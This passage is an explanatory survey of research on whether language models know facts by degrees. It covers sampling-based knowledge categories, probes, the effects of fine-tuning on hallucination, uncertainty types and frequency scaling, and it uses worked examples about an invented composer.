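# Whether language models know facts by degrees, and how partial knowledge is tested

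## What it would mean to know a fact by degrees

A large language model is a computer program that writes by predicting how a text continues, one small piece at a time. Its training text states many facts, and the model can answer questions about some of them without looking anything up. Researchers usually write such a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (France, capital, Paris). Models answer some questions about these facts correctly on every attempt, some on no attempt, and others only on some attempts. Researchers disagree about whether models hold the facts in this last group weakly, or whether each fact is either present or absent and only looks partly known because of averaging and guessing. The answer can matter in practice because a better prompt or a second attempt might bring out a weakly held fact, while a model can produce an absent one only by luck.

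### From a question to a probability

The model first splits a question into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a series of processing steps called layers. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes two operations inside each layer of a transformer, the standard design for language models. Attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, so that in "New Orleans is in" the vector for "Orleans" takes in information from "New". A small neural network then transforms each token's vector separately. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state. The model uses the last token's hidden state at the last layer to compute a probability for every possible next token. After "New Orleans is in", a good model gives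 "Louisiana" a high probability and "aardvark" a very low one.

To write an answer, the software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token each time. Sampling at temperature 1 draws tokens at random, in proportion to their probabilities. A whole answer has a probability too, which Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, write as a product over its tokens:

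P(a | q) = P(a₁ | q) × P(a₂ | q, a₁) × … × P(aₙ | q, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

Here q is the question and a₁ to aₙ are the tokens of the answer a. Greedy decoding can miss the most probable answer. Suppose one first token has probability 0.55 and leads to either of two wrong names with equal chance, while another has probability 0.45 and leads to the right name with probability 0.9. Greedy decoding produces a wrong name with a total probability of 0.275, even though the right name has a total probability of 0.405. A single greedy answer is therefore weak evidence about a model's knowledge.

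A model's parameters are the numbers that determine how each layer transforms its input. Developers set them by running the model on an enormous body of text and adjusting them so that the token that actually came next becomes slightly more probable. A second phase, fine-tuning, often rewards answers that human raters prefer. The parameters normally stay fixed while people use the model, so a fact that the model reliably produces without help from the prompt must somehow be stored in them. Storing a fact in the parameters is called encoding, and producing it on request is called recall.

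### Instruments for looking inside

A probe is a small classifier, usually a linear one, that researchers train to read some property from hidden states alone, such as whether a sentence is true. Probes can learn to detect the wrong property. Herrmann and Levinstein re-tested probes that Azaria and Mitchell had trained to separate true from false statements. The probes scored above 80% on a set of common facts, but accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when the test included negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Most probes also return a number between 0 and 1 whatever the hidden state contains, so a score of 0.5 may mean that the model partly knows the fact or that the probe fails to detect what the model knows.

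A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's hidden states from a large set of directions, using only a few for each input. Each direction is called a latent, and researchers can often interpret one by looking at the inputs that activate it. They can test whether a direction affects the model's behaviour by steering, which means adding the direction to the hidden states while the model is writing and seeing what changes. In an experiment that Herrmann and Levinstein discuss, Marks and Tegmark pushed hidden states from the supposed "true" side to the "false" side and tested whether the model then misjudged simple statements about cities.

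Papers in this literature often report two statistics, AUROC and Spearman correlation. AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If two correct answers score 0.9 and 0.4 and two incorrect ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the correct answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Spearman correlation measures how closely two rankings agree, from −1 to 1. If four people are ranked by fame and then by how well a model answers questions about them, and the two rankings differ only in the order of the last two people, the correlation is 0.8. Neither statistic shows that anything comes in degrees, because a score with only two values can reach an AUROC of 1, and a ranking records the order of the cases but not the distances between them.

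### Four quantities under one name

"Partial knowledge" can mean at least four things, which an invented example can help distinguish. Suppose reference works record ten facts about a composer named Maren Oldervik.

Suppose a model is asked 100 times, in the same words, where a certain woman was born, and it correctly answers "Bergen" 60 times. That frequency is a rough measure of how strongly the model knows the fact. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) used this method with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It sampled 50 answers for each term in two biomedical vocabularies, counted a term's identifier as latent knowledge if at least one answer was right, and set the line between moderate and high latent knowledge at 10% correct. The paper treats success in these samples as a marker of how strongly the model's parameters represent a fact, though other factors can also affect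 the frequency.

The model may also produce six of the ten facts about Oldervik and fail on the other four. That score counts the facts about her that the model can produce, but it doesn't measure how firmly the model holds any of them. *Know-How and Gradability* (Pavese, 2017) quotes a 1949 passage in which the philosopher Gilbert Ryle made the same distinction. Ryle wrote that a boy has partial knowledge of the counties of England if he knows some and not others, but that he cannot have incomplete knowledge of Sussex being an English county.

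Confidence is different again, because a model can be confident in a wrong answer. If Oldervik died in Graz and the model answers "Vienna" 95 times in 100, its confidence is high but it lacks the fact. *KScope* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls this pattern consistent wrong knowledge. It also shows that a single confidence figure can be the same for very different distributions of answers. Entropy, a common measure of how evenly probability spreads over the possible answers, is about 1.37 bits both for three answers with probabilities 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1 and for three with probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, although two answers tie for most likely in the first case and one is clearly ahead in the second.

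Finally, a fact can be easy or hard to recall. The model names Oldervik every time it is asked who wrote the opera *The Salt Road*, but names something else when asked which opera Oldervik wrote. Its parameters evidently encode the link, since the first question reliably brings it out, and the model fails to retrieve the stored fact from the second. A benchmark with one question per fact and one wording per question combines all of these differences into a single percentage.

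### What a switch predicts, and what degrees predict

The known/unknown switch is the hypothesis that a model either has a fact or does not. Graded knowledge is the hypothesis that a model can hold a single fact at intermediate strengths. The obvious way to compare them is to ask a model the same question many times at temperature 1 and measure how often it answers correctly. Under the switch hypothesis, the success rate for Oldervik's birthplace should be near 100% or near the rate achieved by guessing. If models hold facts by degrees, the rates for some questions should settle at intermediate values, such as 30%, 60% or 80%, and stay there as more answers are sampled.

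The guessing rate is rarely zero. A model with no record of Oldervik could still guess from her surname that she is Norwegian and answer "Bergen" a fifth of the time. On an easily guessed question, a model that doesn't know the fact at all can therefore have a low but steady success rate, so a test has to estimate the guessing rate for each question separately.

A steady 60% success rate, well above guessing, is better evidence that a model knows a fact by degrees, but it isn't proof. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Are Language Models Rational?* that a token's probability is how likely it is to appear in a text, not how strongly anyone believes a proposition. If six in ten of the sources in the training text gave Bergen and the rest gave Oslo, a model that had learned those sources perfectly might well answer "Bergen" 60% of the time. Some questions also have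 several correct answers. Gekhman and colleagues note that "NYC" and "New York City" are both right, so a grader who accepts only one of them will find a middling success rate even when the model is reliable.

It is just as easy to make the opposite error, because without sampling, a model's knowledge will look all-or-nothing whether or not it is. Greedy decoding gives the same answer on every run, so a fact the model would get right in 60% of samples and one it would get right in 99% both look perfectly known, and one at 30% may look completely unknown.

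### The mixture problem

In a mixture, each item is all-or-none, but the average across items looks graded. Suppose the model knows six of Oldervik's ten facts perfectly, doesn't know the other four, and never guesses correctly. It scores 60%. Suppose instead that it recalls each of the ten facts 60% of the time. It still averages 60%, but one pass through the ten questions cannot distinguish this case from the first, because the model gets exactly six right on a quarter of such passes.

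Sampling ten answers per fact can distinguish a mixture of known and unknown facts from graded knowledge when both give an average of 60%. In the mixture, the model always answers six of ten facts correctly and never the other four, so six facts have a count of 10 correct answers and four have a count of 0. In the graded case, the model has a 60% chance of answering correctly on every fact, and the counts cluster around 6. About nine facts in ten fall between 4 and 8, roughly one in 165 has a count of 10, and about one in 10,000 has a count of 0. The average is also 60% if the model knows five facts perfectly and guesses the other five with a 20% success rate.

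| | Six facts held, four absent | Ten facts, each recalled 60% of the time | Five facts held, five guessed at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected accuracy | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Correct answers out of ten, fact by fact | 10 for six facts, 0 for four | mostly 4 to 8 | 10 for five facts, mostly 0 to 4 for five |
| Variance of the count | 24 | 2.4 | 16.8 |

The variances in the last row follow from a short formula. For a fact drawn at random from the set, with n independent answers per fact, an average success rate p̄, and a variance V of the success rates across facts,

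variance of the count = n p̄(1 − p̄) + n(n − 1)V.

The first term is sampling noise, and only the second depends on whether facts differ from one another. With one answer per fact, n − 1 is zero, so the second term vanishes. An experimenter who has only one answer per question therefore cannot distinguish the mixture from the graded case, however large the benchmark is, unless they know something else about the facts.

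Ten samples are enough for this example because the cases are extreme. Facts at 60% and 80% produce overlapping counts, and formal statistical tests for mixtures need more data. When Xiao and colleagues tuned their procedure on one medical dataset with one model, the classification of questions settled after about 100 answers, spread over 20 wordings of each question. Pooling answers across wordings can obscure a mixture within a single fact. If the model always answers correctly under 12 of the 20 wordings and never under the other eight, the pooled rate is 60%, even though the answer under any one wording is all or nothing. Only repeated samples within each wording would reveal this pattern, and researchers would still have to decide whether to call it a weak fact or a strong fact with unreliable recall.

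### Whether knowledge and belief allow degrees

Many philosophers would object to the phrase "partial knowledge of a fact" because they think that knowing that something is so is, as Fred Dretske put it, "not a matter of degree". Pavese, who cites Dretske, calls this position absolutism. When people say that a politician knows very well that the economy is changing, they are, on Pavese's account, grading the politician's confidence, awareness or evidence rather than the knowledge itself. Hetherington (2005), in *Knowing (How It Is) That P*, is one of the few to disagree. Someone can know more or less about how it is that a thing is so, and he thinks knowing that it is so is connected closely enough to this to come in degrees too.

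Ryle accepted that know-how, the capacity to do something, comes in degrees, so it matters what kind of thing a model's knowledge of a fact is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes two rival views. Representationalists take a belief to be something like a stored record that the mind retrieves when needed, while dispositionalists take it to be a pattern in what the believer does and would do. Eric Schwitzgebel, a dispositionalist, objects in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* that representations seem to be either fully present or wholly absent, whereas believing is continuous. His *In Between* (2001) adds that people are often in states that neither "believes" nor "does not believe" describes accurately, and that degrees of confidence do not adequately describe these states either. A model that answers Bergen when a question is worded one way and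 Oslo when it is worded another seems to be a plausible example of such a state. Stored representations need not be all-or-nothing, however. Training leaves a neural network with a set of adjustable numbers, and nothing in that format prevents a stored association from being weak.

Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with text, have mostly used a less demanding notion of knowledge. Since a 2019 study by Petroni and colleagues, many have credited a model with a fact if it correctly fills the gap in a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is __". In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) object that the same model may complete that sentence with Berlin and a reworded version with Hamburg. They restate five philosophical definitions of knowledge for language models. They define belief as high confidence in a claim relative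 to the alternatives, so even a yes-or-no judgment about whether a model believes something rests on a matter of degree. The last column of the table shows how much room for degrees each restated definition seems to leave.

| Definition, with a philosopher who defends it | The model knows a claim if | Room for degrees |
|---|---|---|
| True belief (Sartwell) | the claim is true, the model believes it and all that follows from it, and believes nothing that contradicts it | in confidence; none in consistency |
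| Justified true belief (Nozick) | the claim is true, the model believes it, and a partial justification is available | in confidence and in the quality of the justification |
| Knowledge as basic (Williamson) | the claim is in the model's "knowledge bank" | none |
| Intellectual virtue (Zagzebski) | the claim is true and the model believes it purely because of an aim at truth | in confidence |
| Predictive success (Austin) | the model probably has true beliefs about the claim and its relevant consequences | throughout |

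Whether a model knows a fact can depend on the definition of knowledge. Fierro and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct whether platypuses are mammals, and it answered yes. It also answered that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals do not, which implies that platypuses are not mammals. Under the true-belief definition, the model therefore does not know that platypuses are mammals. It does know this under the predictive definition, because "mammals do not lay eggs" is right nearly all the time. One contradiction is enough to rule out knowledge under the true-belief definition, and a model with patchy knowledge of the world will nearly always have one somewhere.

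Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and a little over a third computer scientists. Among the philosophers, 54% said that current language models don't know anything and 11% said they do. The computer scientists split almost evenly, with 31% against and 34% in favour. Respondents from both fields liked the virtue definition, which is about the hardest of the five to test on a model. The survey dates from 2024, and opinions may have changed as the models have.

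Belief is easier to study than knowledge, and it can involve degrees in two ways. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for calling an internal representation a belief. It should be accurate on questions the model would be expected to get right; coherent across negations, combinations and rewordings; uniform across subject areas; and used by the model to produce its output. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser extent, so it can be more or less like a belief. Separately, the belief itself may be either on/off or a credence, which is a strength of belief between 0 and 1. A representation could fully meet all four standards and still record only "true" or "false". So evidence that a model's beliefs are patchy or incoherent is not evidence that it holds any of them to an intermediate degree.

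For credence there is at least a formula. Hofweber and colleagues ask the model whether a claim p is the case, add up the probabilities of all the ways of assenting, as(p), and of dissenting, ds(p), and define

credence(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p)).

If assent has a total probability of 0.3, dissent 0.1, and evasive replies the remaining 0.6, the credence is 0.3/0.4, or 0.75. This formula can assign a number to any claim, but the authors doubt that every model has beliefs to measure. They argue that a false belief is defective, whereas the internal states of a model trained only to continue text are defective only if they predict the text badly. Fine-tuning that rewards truthful answers could make truth the standard for those states. The authors concede that the formula would fail for a model able to lie.

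Whether such numbers behave like degrees of belief is disputed. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites work by Freedman and Toni suggesting that models cannot report credences that satisfy even the basic axioms of probability. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) uses a looser standard, under which a system has beliefs if attributing them to it predicts its actions well enough. By that standard, the probabilities that highly capable models state in words are fairly good measurements of their beliefs, at least in the decision problems tested. The two findings are compatible, since human credences also break the axioms and people still act on them predictably.

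Coherence, which looked like the strictest requirement in the platypus case, can also come in degrees. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) uses a probe to sort statements into believed, disbelieved and suspended. The threshold for belief is the lowest probability of truth that the probe gives to any believed statement. A belief's stability is the share of the other believed or suspended statements on which it can be conditioned while its probability stays above the threshold. A model might support "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" equally, yet also assign some plausibility to "Oslo is in Sweden", which makes the Oslo belief more fragile. Across 12 models and three subject areas, the probability of a belief taken alone typically accounted for less than half of the variation in stability. Among beliefs of similar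 probability, the less stable ones shifted more under conversational challenge in 83.3% of the combinations of model and subject area. These results all depend on a probe and are subject to the usual weaknesses of probes.

The threshold in that design also makes the dispute over absolutism somewhat less important. A state that is either present or absent can depend on a quantity that varies smoothly, so Dretske could be right about the word "know" even if a model can hold a fact such as Oldervik's birthplace more or less strongly, anywhere from not at all to with certainty. Experiments on language models bear on the underlying quantity, and their results would be the same whichever side was right about the word.

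## Sorting facts by how often the model answers correctly

Researchers can ask a model for the same fact many times and count the correct answers. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) wanted to find out what happens when developers fine-tune a model on facts it doesn't already know, so they needed a way to identify those facts. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, they used the count of correct answers to sort facts into four categories. Later researchers have based several schemes on these categories.

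### Four categories from 170 answers

The researchers took their questions from EntityQuestions, a dataset that fills templates such as "Where was [E] born?" with facts from the public database Wikidata. They used a version of Google's PaLM 2-S that had not been trained to follow instructions, so each prompt began with four solved questions of the same type to show the model the format. The choice of solved questions can change the model's answer, so they asked every question under ten prompts, each with a different set of four.

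For each of the ten prompts, they collected one greedy answer and 16 answers sampled at temperature 0.5, for a total of 170 answers per question. They counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched the reference answer. They then computed the share of correct answers separately for the ten greedy answers and the 160 sampled ones.

| Category | Ten greedy answers | 160 sampled answers | Share of questions |
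|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | all correct | not considered | 24% |
| Maybe known | some correct, some wrong | not considered | 23% |
| Weakly known | all wrong | at least one correct | 17% |
| Unknown | all wrong | all wrong | 36% |

The capital of Toledo District, in Belize, is Punta Gorda. The model's greedy answer was Punta Gorda under some prompts and Belmopan under others, so this fact counts as "maybe known". When asked what Scott McGrew does for a living, the model gave greedy answers such as "film director" and "actor", but the correct answer, "journalist", appeared among the samples, so that fact counts as "weakly known".

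Sampled answers affect a fact's category only when every greedy answer is wrong, so a highly known fact may have a 55% or a 99% chance of being answered correctly under each prompt. A fact is "maybe known" when the examples in the prompt affect whether the greedy answer is correct. This can happen because the model's knowledge of the fact is weak, or because the model is nearly certain of its answer under every prompt but wrong under some.

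Exact matching can also reject good answers. Gekhman and colleagues checked 100 rejected answers by hand and found that 90 were wrong, 6 were paraphrases of the right answer, and 4 were either more specific or less specific than the reference.

### What fine-tuning does to each category

To test whether the labels described more than one batch of answers, Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned the model on sets of 6,142 questions with different proportions of known and unknown facts. They trained for up to 50 epochs, or passes through the set, and then tested the model on questions whose subjects and objects did not appear in the training set. The model therefore had to rely on what it had learned before fine-tuning, so the researchers could treat a fall in test accuracy as a rise in hallucination, by which they meant wrong answers to questions the model could previously answer.

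The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Accuracy on held-out questions peaked after five to ten epochs, when the model had learned most of the known training facts and few of the unknown ones. Further training taught it the unknown facts but lowered its accuracy on the held-out questions. When half the training facts were unknown, accuracy fell from 43.0% at the peak to 38.8% after 50 epochs.

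A linear model fitted the whole set of experiments well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known facts learned / training set size) − 8.3 × (unknown facts learned / training set size).

In the equation, which accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy, each additional tenth of the training set that consists of learned unknown facts lowers accuracy by about 0.8 percentage points. The drop was about 0.3 points on test questions about relations that never appeared in training. When the researchers replaced the answers to unknown training questions with "I don't know", accuracy on the questions the model chose to answer stayed at 61.8% however long they trained it, although it answered slightly fewer questions with longer training.

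To compare the categories, they also trained the model on one category at a time. Each cell in the table shows the percentage accuracy at the early peak, followed by that after 50 epochs.

| Training facts | All test facts | Highly known | Maybe known | Weakly known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5 / 40.0 | 98.7 / 98.4 | 60.1 / 58.8 | 9.0 / 8.5 | 0.6 / 0.7 |
| Maybe known | 43.6 / 43.2 | 98.4 / 97.5 | 69.9 / 68.2 | 12.1 / 12.9 | 1.0 / 1.3 |
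| Weakly known | 39.2 / 35.4 | 95.0 / 73.5 | 59.2 / 55.8 | 8.6 / 17.2 | 0.4 / 2.2 |
| Unknown | 37.5 / 25.8 | 95.6 / 55.8 | 52.9 / 36.6 | 6.5 / 12.2 | 0.6 / 3.2 |

With every training set, the model did best on highly known test facts, followed by maybe known, weakly known and unknown ones. By the end of training, overall accuracy had fallen from its peak by 11.7 points when the training facts were unknown, by 3.8 when they were weakly known, and by half a point or less when they were maybe known or highly known. Training on maybe known facts gave the best overall results, apparently because it taught the model to handle facts of that kind.

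So the categories predict how the model will behave on a differently worded task and after its parameters have changed. This doesn't rule out a mixture, because a category that combined firmly held facts the prompts failed to bring out with absent facts the model guessed would also fall between its neighbours. Three relations, which ask for a country or a capital, supply 70% of the highly known test questions but only 7% of the unknown ones. A model can often guess a country from a name, so some of the difference between the columns may reflect how easy the answers are to guess.

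Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, replicated the main finding on newer models, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. They trained on 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts, and tested on highly known facts held back from training. In the smallest model, accuracy on the held-back facts rose to 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. Accuracy stayed stable when the training set contained only known facts. They left out the two middle categories, so their experiment confirms that the extremes differ but doesn't test whether there is anything in between.

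Kaplan and colleagues also investigated why training on unknown facts does harm. They trained models on invented facts and found that facts about invented names that resembled real ones caused forgetting, while facts about random identifiers caused almost none, even when there were a million of them. They concluded that new facts mostly interfere with stored facts about similar things. The 2024 paper had suggested that training on unknown facts teaches a model to produce answers without any basis in what it knows, but in that case the facts about random identifiers should have done damage too. When Kaplan and colleagues added a penalty for drifting away from the model's earlier output probabilities, the loss shrank to about two points and the model still learned the new facts. The amount of harm an unknown fact does in training is therefore a poor measure of how unknown it is.

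### Dividing up the wrong answers

The four-category scheme treats a model that gives the same wrong answer every time exactly like one that gives a different wrong answer every time. Fang and Tang (2025), in *Decoding Knowledge in Large Language Models*, separated these cases. They collected one greedy answer and six sampled ones per question and defined six categories:

- **Highly known:** every answer is correct.
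- **Maybe known:** the greedy answer is correct but the samples are not all correct.
- **Weakly known:** the greedy answer is wrong and at least one sample is correct.
- **Unconfident unknown:** every answer is wrong and they all differ.
- **May confident unknown:** every answer is wrong and some of them repeat.
- **Confident unknown:** the model gives one wrong answer every time.

For the last three, confidence is the share of answers that match the most common one. Fang and Tang took the names of the first three from the 2024 scheme, but they use one greedy answer instead of ten, which changes what the names mean. "Maybe known" now refers to variation between samples rather than between prompts.

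They applied the scheme to 3,000 questions and seven models. The more accurate models had larger shares of both highly known facts and confident unknown ones, so their confidence was higher whether or not they were right. They also report that at the last layer of Llama-3-8B, the probability of the correct answer on confident unknown questions is about 0.4, and they describe this probability as the frequency of correct responses. This is hard to interpret, because a question counts as confident unknown only if the model gives no correct responses to it. Either the figure measures something else, such as the probability of individual tokens, or the labels miss many correct answers the model could produce.

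Xiao and colleagues replaced fixed cut-offs with statistical tests in KScope. They treat a model's answers to a question as draws from a probability distribution and try to work out which answers are its modes, meaning the answers that share the highest probability. If there is one mode, the model's knowledge is consistent. If there are several but not all the options are modes, it is conflicting. Each of these can be correct or wrong, depending on whether the right answer is among the modes, and if all the options are equally likely, knowledge is absent. With three options, the procedure runs as follows:

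1. Test whether more than half of the responses are invalid, for example because the model refused to answer. If so, knowledge is absent.
2. Test whether the valid answers differ from an even spread over the three options. If they don't differ significantly, knowledge is absent.
3. Test whether two of the options are jointly more likely than the third. If no pair passes, knowledge is absent.
4. Test whether one of the remaining two is more likely than the other. If it is, knowledge is consistent; otherwise it is conflicting.

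The researchers tested nine models on four sets of questions, two medical and two general. Consistent knowledge, right or wrong, was more common than conflicting knowledge. When knowledge conflicted, the right answer was usually among those the model gave most often. Within each family of models, the larger ones had more knowledge that was both consistent and correct.

The label "consistent" covers a wide range, so this result doesn't clearly support the idea of a known/unknown switch. With 100 answers divided between two options, a 59–41 split is significant at the paper's 5% level, so a question the model gets right 59% of the time can get the same label as one it always gets right. More samples would also turn some conflicting cases into consistent ones, since a 55% majority is significant with 1,000 answers but not with 100. The models also reasoned step by step before choosing an option,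 which may have made some answers more uniform than the stored facts alone would have.

The consistent wrong status does seem to be a real category. When Xiao and colleagues gave models a passage containing the right answer, shortening the passage while keeping its key content helped in every status except consistent wrong, where adding details about the passage's source was more effective.

A fourth scheme, from Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026) in *FAITH*, asks each question only six times, at temperature 0.2 and with a different solved example each time. The model counts as having knowledge if at least one answer is correct, and as having "honesty" if all six answers mean the same thing (zero entropy over meanings). Combining the two criteria gives four states. The name "honesty" is misleading, because a model that repeats one false answer six times counts as honest but lacking knowledge.

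Dong and colleagues put these states into the training prompts as phrases because they think a model can use words better than raw confidence scores. Their trained models were more accurate than those from several competing methods. But the method also includes a new reward and a component that looks up passages in Wikipedia, so its success is weak evidence for the four states themselves.

### One set of answers under four schemes

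Suppose we ask four models where the invented composer Maren Oldervik was born. The right answer is Bergen, and the other options are Oslo and Stavanger. Each model gives ten greedy answers, one per prompt, and 100 sampled answers. The table applies each scheme's rules to these same answers, ignoring the papers' differences in sample count and temperature.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
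|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy answers | Bergen every time | Oslo every time | Bergen under four prompts, Oslo under six, including the first | Oslo every time |
| Samples: Bergen / Oslo / Stavanger | 60 / 38 / 2 | 38 / 60 / 2 | 34 / 33 / 33 | 0 / 100 / 0 |
| Gekhman and colleagues | highly known | weakly known | maybe known | unknown |
| Fang and Tang | maybe known | weakly known | weakly known | confident unknown |
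| Xiao and colleagues | consistent correct | consistent wrong | absent | consistent wrong |
| Dong and colleagues | knowledge, no honesty | knowledge, no honesty | knowledge, no honesty | no knowledge, honesty |

Model B can be described as having weak knowledge of the right answer or consistent knowledge of a wrong one. Both descriptions are accurate, because Bergen comes up too often to be a stray token and Oslo is still the most frequent answer. Model C is harder to classify. Its samples are what a model would produce if it picked one of the three cities at random, but only KScope's rules class this as ignorance. The other three schemes class it as some knowledge because they don't estimate how often a guess would succeed.

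The schemes also differ in how they divide the range. FAITH puts models A and B in the same state, even though one usually gets the question right and the other usually gets it wrong. KScope groups B with D, although B gives the right answer in 38 samples and D never does. For a researcher who wants to know whether a model holds a fact at an intermediate strength, the counts of correct answers are more useful than any of the labels.

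### How many wrong answers make a fact unknown

Three of the four schemes withhold the word "known" only if the model never answers correctly, which makes the label depend on how many times the researcher asks. If each answer has an independent probability p of being correct, the chance of seeing no correct answer in n attempts is

P(no correct answer) = (1 − p)ⁿ.

If the model recalls a fact with probability 0.1, eight samples will include no correct answer 43% of the time. At a probability of 0.001, 1,000 samples will include no correct answer 37% of the time.

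| Probability of a correct answer | 6 samples | 8 samples | 160 samples | 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 53% | 43% | under 0.001% | practically 0 |
| 0.01 | 94% | 92% | 20% | 0.004% |
| 0.001 | 99% | 99% | 85% | 37% |

The formula can also be used in reverse, to find which success rates a run of wrong answers rules out. After six wrong answers out of six, a researcher can rule out with 95% confidence only success rates above 39%. After 160 wrong answers out of 160, that limit falls to about 1.9%. No finite number of samples brings it to zero, so labeling a fact "unknown" means only that the model recalls it less often than the test could detect.

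Temperature has an even larger effect. Sampling at temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the right answer is a single token with probability 0.1 and a wrong one has probability 0.9. At temperature 0.5, the setting in the 2024 study, the right answer's probability falls to about 1.2%, and there is a 14% chance that none of 160 samples contains it. At temperature 0.2, as in FAITH, its probability falls to about one in 59,000, and six samples will almost certainly not include it. Fang and Tang acknowledge that both the number of samples and the temperature could change their labels.

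Drawing more answers per prompt can't make up for using too few prompts. If one prompt in 20 reliably brings out a fact and the others never do, a random set of ten prompts misses it 60% of the time, however many answers the researcher draws under each. Gekhman and colleagues found that when they used fewer than ten prompts, the fine-tuned model correctly answered more of the questions labeled unknown, so the label was less reliable. With all ten, accuracy on those questions never rose above 3.2%. They also tested a method that shows the model the right answer and uses the probability it gives to "true". When both methods marked the same share of questions as unknown, the fine-tuned model got more of them right under this alternative.

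Asking the model the same question more times gives it more chances to guess the answer. If a blind guess is right 2% of the time, 160 independent guesses include at least one correct answer 96% of the time, which is enough for the fact to count as weakly known. "Journalist" for Scott McGrew could easily be such a guess, since there aren't many common occupations. Taking more samples therefore moves facts the model weakly knows out of the unknown category, but it also adds lucky guesses to the weakly known category.

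A threshold above zero makes a single lucky answer less important. *Know More, Know Clearer* (2026) counts a fact as mastered if the average accuracy over sampled answers is at least 0.80, with a tolerance of 0.10. *Deep Learning-based Method for Expressing Knowledge Boundary of Black-Box LLM* (2026) uses a continuous score to separate "know" and "unknow" from a middle state it calls "sciolism", an old word for superficial knowledge. But researchers choose where to put the threshold, and defining a middle band on a continuous scale doesn't show that facts cluster there.

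### Several right answers, and less specific ones

All four schemes assume that a question has one right answer, so a spread of answers looks like a gap in the model's knowledge. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* that a spread can also arise because a prompt has many good continuations. "Vänern is the largest lake in ..." has essentially one correct continuation, Sweden, so a model that spreads its probability over several answers lacks knowledge. "Vänern is ..." has many, so even a model that knew everything about the lake would spread its probability over them. More training can remove the first kind of uncertainty, called epistemic, but not the second, called aleatoric.

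Output probabilities alone don't distinguish epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. Ahdritz and colleagues used a much larger model as a stand-in for the truth. They classed a small model's uncertainty about the next token as epistemic if the large model was nearly certain, and as roughly aleatoric if the large model was also uncertain. They then trained probes on the small model's hidden states to predict which class a token belonged to.

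With the 7-billion and 65-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA, probes trained on Wikipedia articles reached an AUROC above 0.9 on other Wikipedia text and above 0.8 on different material such as code. The two models tend to be uncertain in the same places, so the researchers also trained probes on tokens where the small model was about equally uncertain. The small model's hidden states therefore seem to carry some information about why it is uncertain. But the large model also lacks some facts, and the experiment counts any fact that neither model knows as unknowable. The easiest version of the test also left out tokens on which the large model was moderately certain, where the two kinds of uncertainty would be most likely to mix.

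They also tried a method that needs no large model or trained probe. They appended one of the small model's own candidate continuations to the prompt, repeated the prompt after it, and checked whether the model then settled on that continuation. They expected the model to tend to copy the continuation when it lacks the fact, but to still give weight to several when many continuations are valid. The method distinguished the two cases better than chance.

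In sampling studies, the simplest precaution is to choose questions with one answer. Gekhman and colleagues removed questions with several answers, about 4% of the dataset. But even a question with one answer can have correct replies at different levels of detail. *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (Yona, 2024) gives the example of Barack Obama's date of birth, for which "August 4, 1961" and "1961" are both right. Exact matching rejects "1961" if the reference answer is the full date. If a model always answered "1961", Fang and Tang's rules would classify it as a confident unknown. FAITH would classify it as having both knowledge and honesty, because it accepts any answer that contains the reference or is contained in it.

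Yona added less specific answers to EntityQuestions and tested a decoding method that gives a vaguer answer when the model is less certain. With those answers counted as correct, the method raised accuracy by nearly 20 points on average, and by more for rare entities. Some of that gain may come from guessing, since a year is easier to guess than a date and a country easier than a town. The rest comes from knowledge that exact matching did not credit. The model may know the year firmly but not the day, as with Ryle's boy and his counties.

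## How recall grows with exposure and model size

The more often a model's training text mentions something, the more accurately the model answers questions about it. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) describes two 2023 studies that established this pattern. Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the number of training documents that contained the relevant entity, and Mallen and colleagues found that models answer reliably from memory only about popular entities. Both results are averages over many questions, so they don't show how a model learns a single fact. Each exposure could strengthen the fact a little, or the model could learn it all at once after enough exposures, which would happen sooner for frequent facts.

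### A curve for model size and topic frequency

Smith and colleagues combined frequency and model size in one formula. Their argument starts from the fact that a hidden state made of 1,000 numbers has only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another. A model that represents more concepts than that must use overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition. When the model reads out one concept, it also picks up a little of every concept whose direction overlaps with it, which adds noise. For random directions in N dimensions, the typical overlap is about 1/√N, which is 0.1 for 100 dimensions and 0.01 for 10,000.

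The argument then assumes that a concept's signal grows with its frequency f in the training text, and that the model recalls the concept if the signal exceeds the noise:

f^b > 1/√N,

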